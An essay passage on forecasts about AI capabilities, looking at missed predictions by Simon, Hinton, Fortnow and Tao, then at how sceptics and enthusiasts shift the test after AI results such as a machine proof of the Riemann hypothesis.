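After using Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026) calls it "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. The model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition leaves out work in the physical world and work with other people, which make up most jobs.

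Machines have generally been slower to succeed at physical tasks. Dreyfus claimed that a computer could not be expected to move an arm fast enough for ping-pong. In 2024 a robot arm at Google DeepMind won 13 of its 29 matches against people. It beat every beginner and lost to every advanced player, so it was well within the human range, though only at ping-pong. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but only in areas their operators have chosen. A licensed human driver, by contrast, can hire an unfamiliar car on her first visit to a country and drive it to a village in the hills.

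### Forecasts that came too early and too late

Optimists have a poor record too. Herbert Simon's forecast about chess was off by thirty years. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would be better at the job within five years. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists five years later. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, so even a program that read every scan perfectly would not do the whole job.

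More recently, people who know the field well have erred in the other direction.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | A computer will do well in five-minute imitation games by about 2000 | GPT-4.5 did so in 2025 |
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer will be chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do by 1985 | Not true by 1985, or by the end of 2026 |
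| Fortnow, 2022 | AI is a long way from filling in and checking the proofs in a research paper | By 2026 AI was finding new proofs itself |
| Tao, shortly before the proof | AI might help to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2050 | Alpöge and Claude proved it in 2026 |

Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he had not imagined such a change could come in less than five years, and has given up predicting what AI will prove next. Tao was not unusually cautious. Mowshowitz recounts that forecasts on the site Metaculus pointed to the 2040s in July, and still pointed to about 2035 a week before the announcement.

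The table lists conspicuous misses, so it can't be used to estimate how often forecasters are wrong. Missed dates also aren't direct evidence about what is possible. Herbert Simon's mistake in 1965 doesn't show that machines will never do all human work, and Tao's doesn't show that they will do it soon. But several of the best-informed people misjudged by decades how far off a particular achievement was. That is a reason to put less trust in a strong feeling that some ability is permanently out of reach or about to arrive.

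### When a sceptic may change the test

After a machine succeeds, sceptics often say that the task was never the real test. This can look like cheating, and sometimes it is.

Sceptics who stopped using chess as a test of general intelligence after Deep Blue beat the world champion were correcting a mistake, as long as they also admitted that computers could play chess after all. Among people, skill at chess tends to go with other intellectual abilities, so it was reasonable to expect that a machine able to beat the champion could do much else. But Deep Blue could not play draughts or discuss the news, which showed that chess was a poor sign of general intelligence in machines.

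A critic may reason that a task cannot have needed real insight because a machine did it. She can say this after any success, so no result could refute her claim that machines lack insight, but only because the claim no longer rules out anything a machine might do. If she wants it to limit what machines can achieve, she has to name something they will not achieve, preferably before anyone has tried.

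In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, the computer scientist Gasarch (2026) openly reconsiders his doubts about AI in mathematics. After an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, he suggested that such results might be rare, because this one was only a counterexample and used known mathematics. By September OpenAI had solved ten more problems, and he found his reasons weak on review. The counterexample had required an infinite family of cases, which is close to an ordinary proof, and he suspected that 99% of all theorems use known mathematics. On 1 September he had also said that he would write about AI and mathematics once AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. He and Fortnow agreed that this might take a while. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them on 8 September, and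 he wrote the post.

The Riemann hypothesis was a good test for the same reason. People had been naming it in advance for years, whereas with most of the earlier results, one could wonder whether AI had solved whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it.

The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis has already prompted a new standard for what counts as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to be intelligible and that mathematicians must be able to share its ideas with one another. On their view, a proof that only a computer can follow does not serve the purpose of a proof. By contrast, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, predicts that people will look back on the proof as the event that showed them machines were now better than they were at perhaps the hardest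 kind of thinking there is.

De Toffoli and Duede have a better case than the timing suggests. Philosophers made the same complaint in the 1970s about the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, so it was not invented to belittle Claude. The Riemann proof is also hard to learn from. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it would fill about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge himself suspects most of it is unnecessary. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

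But their standard is about what mathematicians want from a proof. The Riemann hypothesis is true whether or not anyone can read the proof, and people had failed for 167 years to find one. AI results can also meet the standard. Within five days a 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof had appeared, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it, though it is still far from enjoyable to read. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came closer to meeting the standard, because within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs written for people to follow. Human mathematicians wrote those explanations, so De Toffoli and Duede could next ask for an AI that finds a deep proof and explains it well, which would be a fair test that a machine could pass.

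Enthusiasts also change the test. Someone who says every ten years that human-level machines are ten years away protects the claim from being disproved, just as a sceptic does by dismissing every success. Mollick excludes physical work from his claim, which is acceptable because he says so, but quoting his "almost" as if it covered jobs such as plumbing would misrepresent him.

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow predicts that he will not live to see a proof that P differs from NP "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network, and he thinks nobody has a good approach. A reader replied that people might once have said the same about Johannes Kepler's conjecture on the best way to stack spheres, which also required ruling out every alternative, and which mathematicians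 eventually proved. Fortnow's prediction covers people as well as machines, so it is about how hard the problem is. A month earlier, he had made a claim about machines in particular, that the problem needs new techniques which AI "won't come up with on its own". That claim is much narrower than what he would have said in 2022, but it would clearly be refuted if an AI came up with such techniques by itself.
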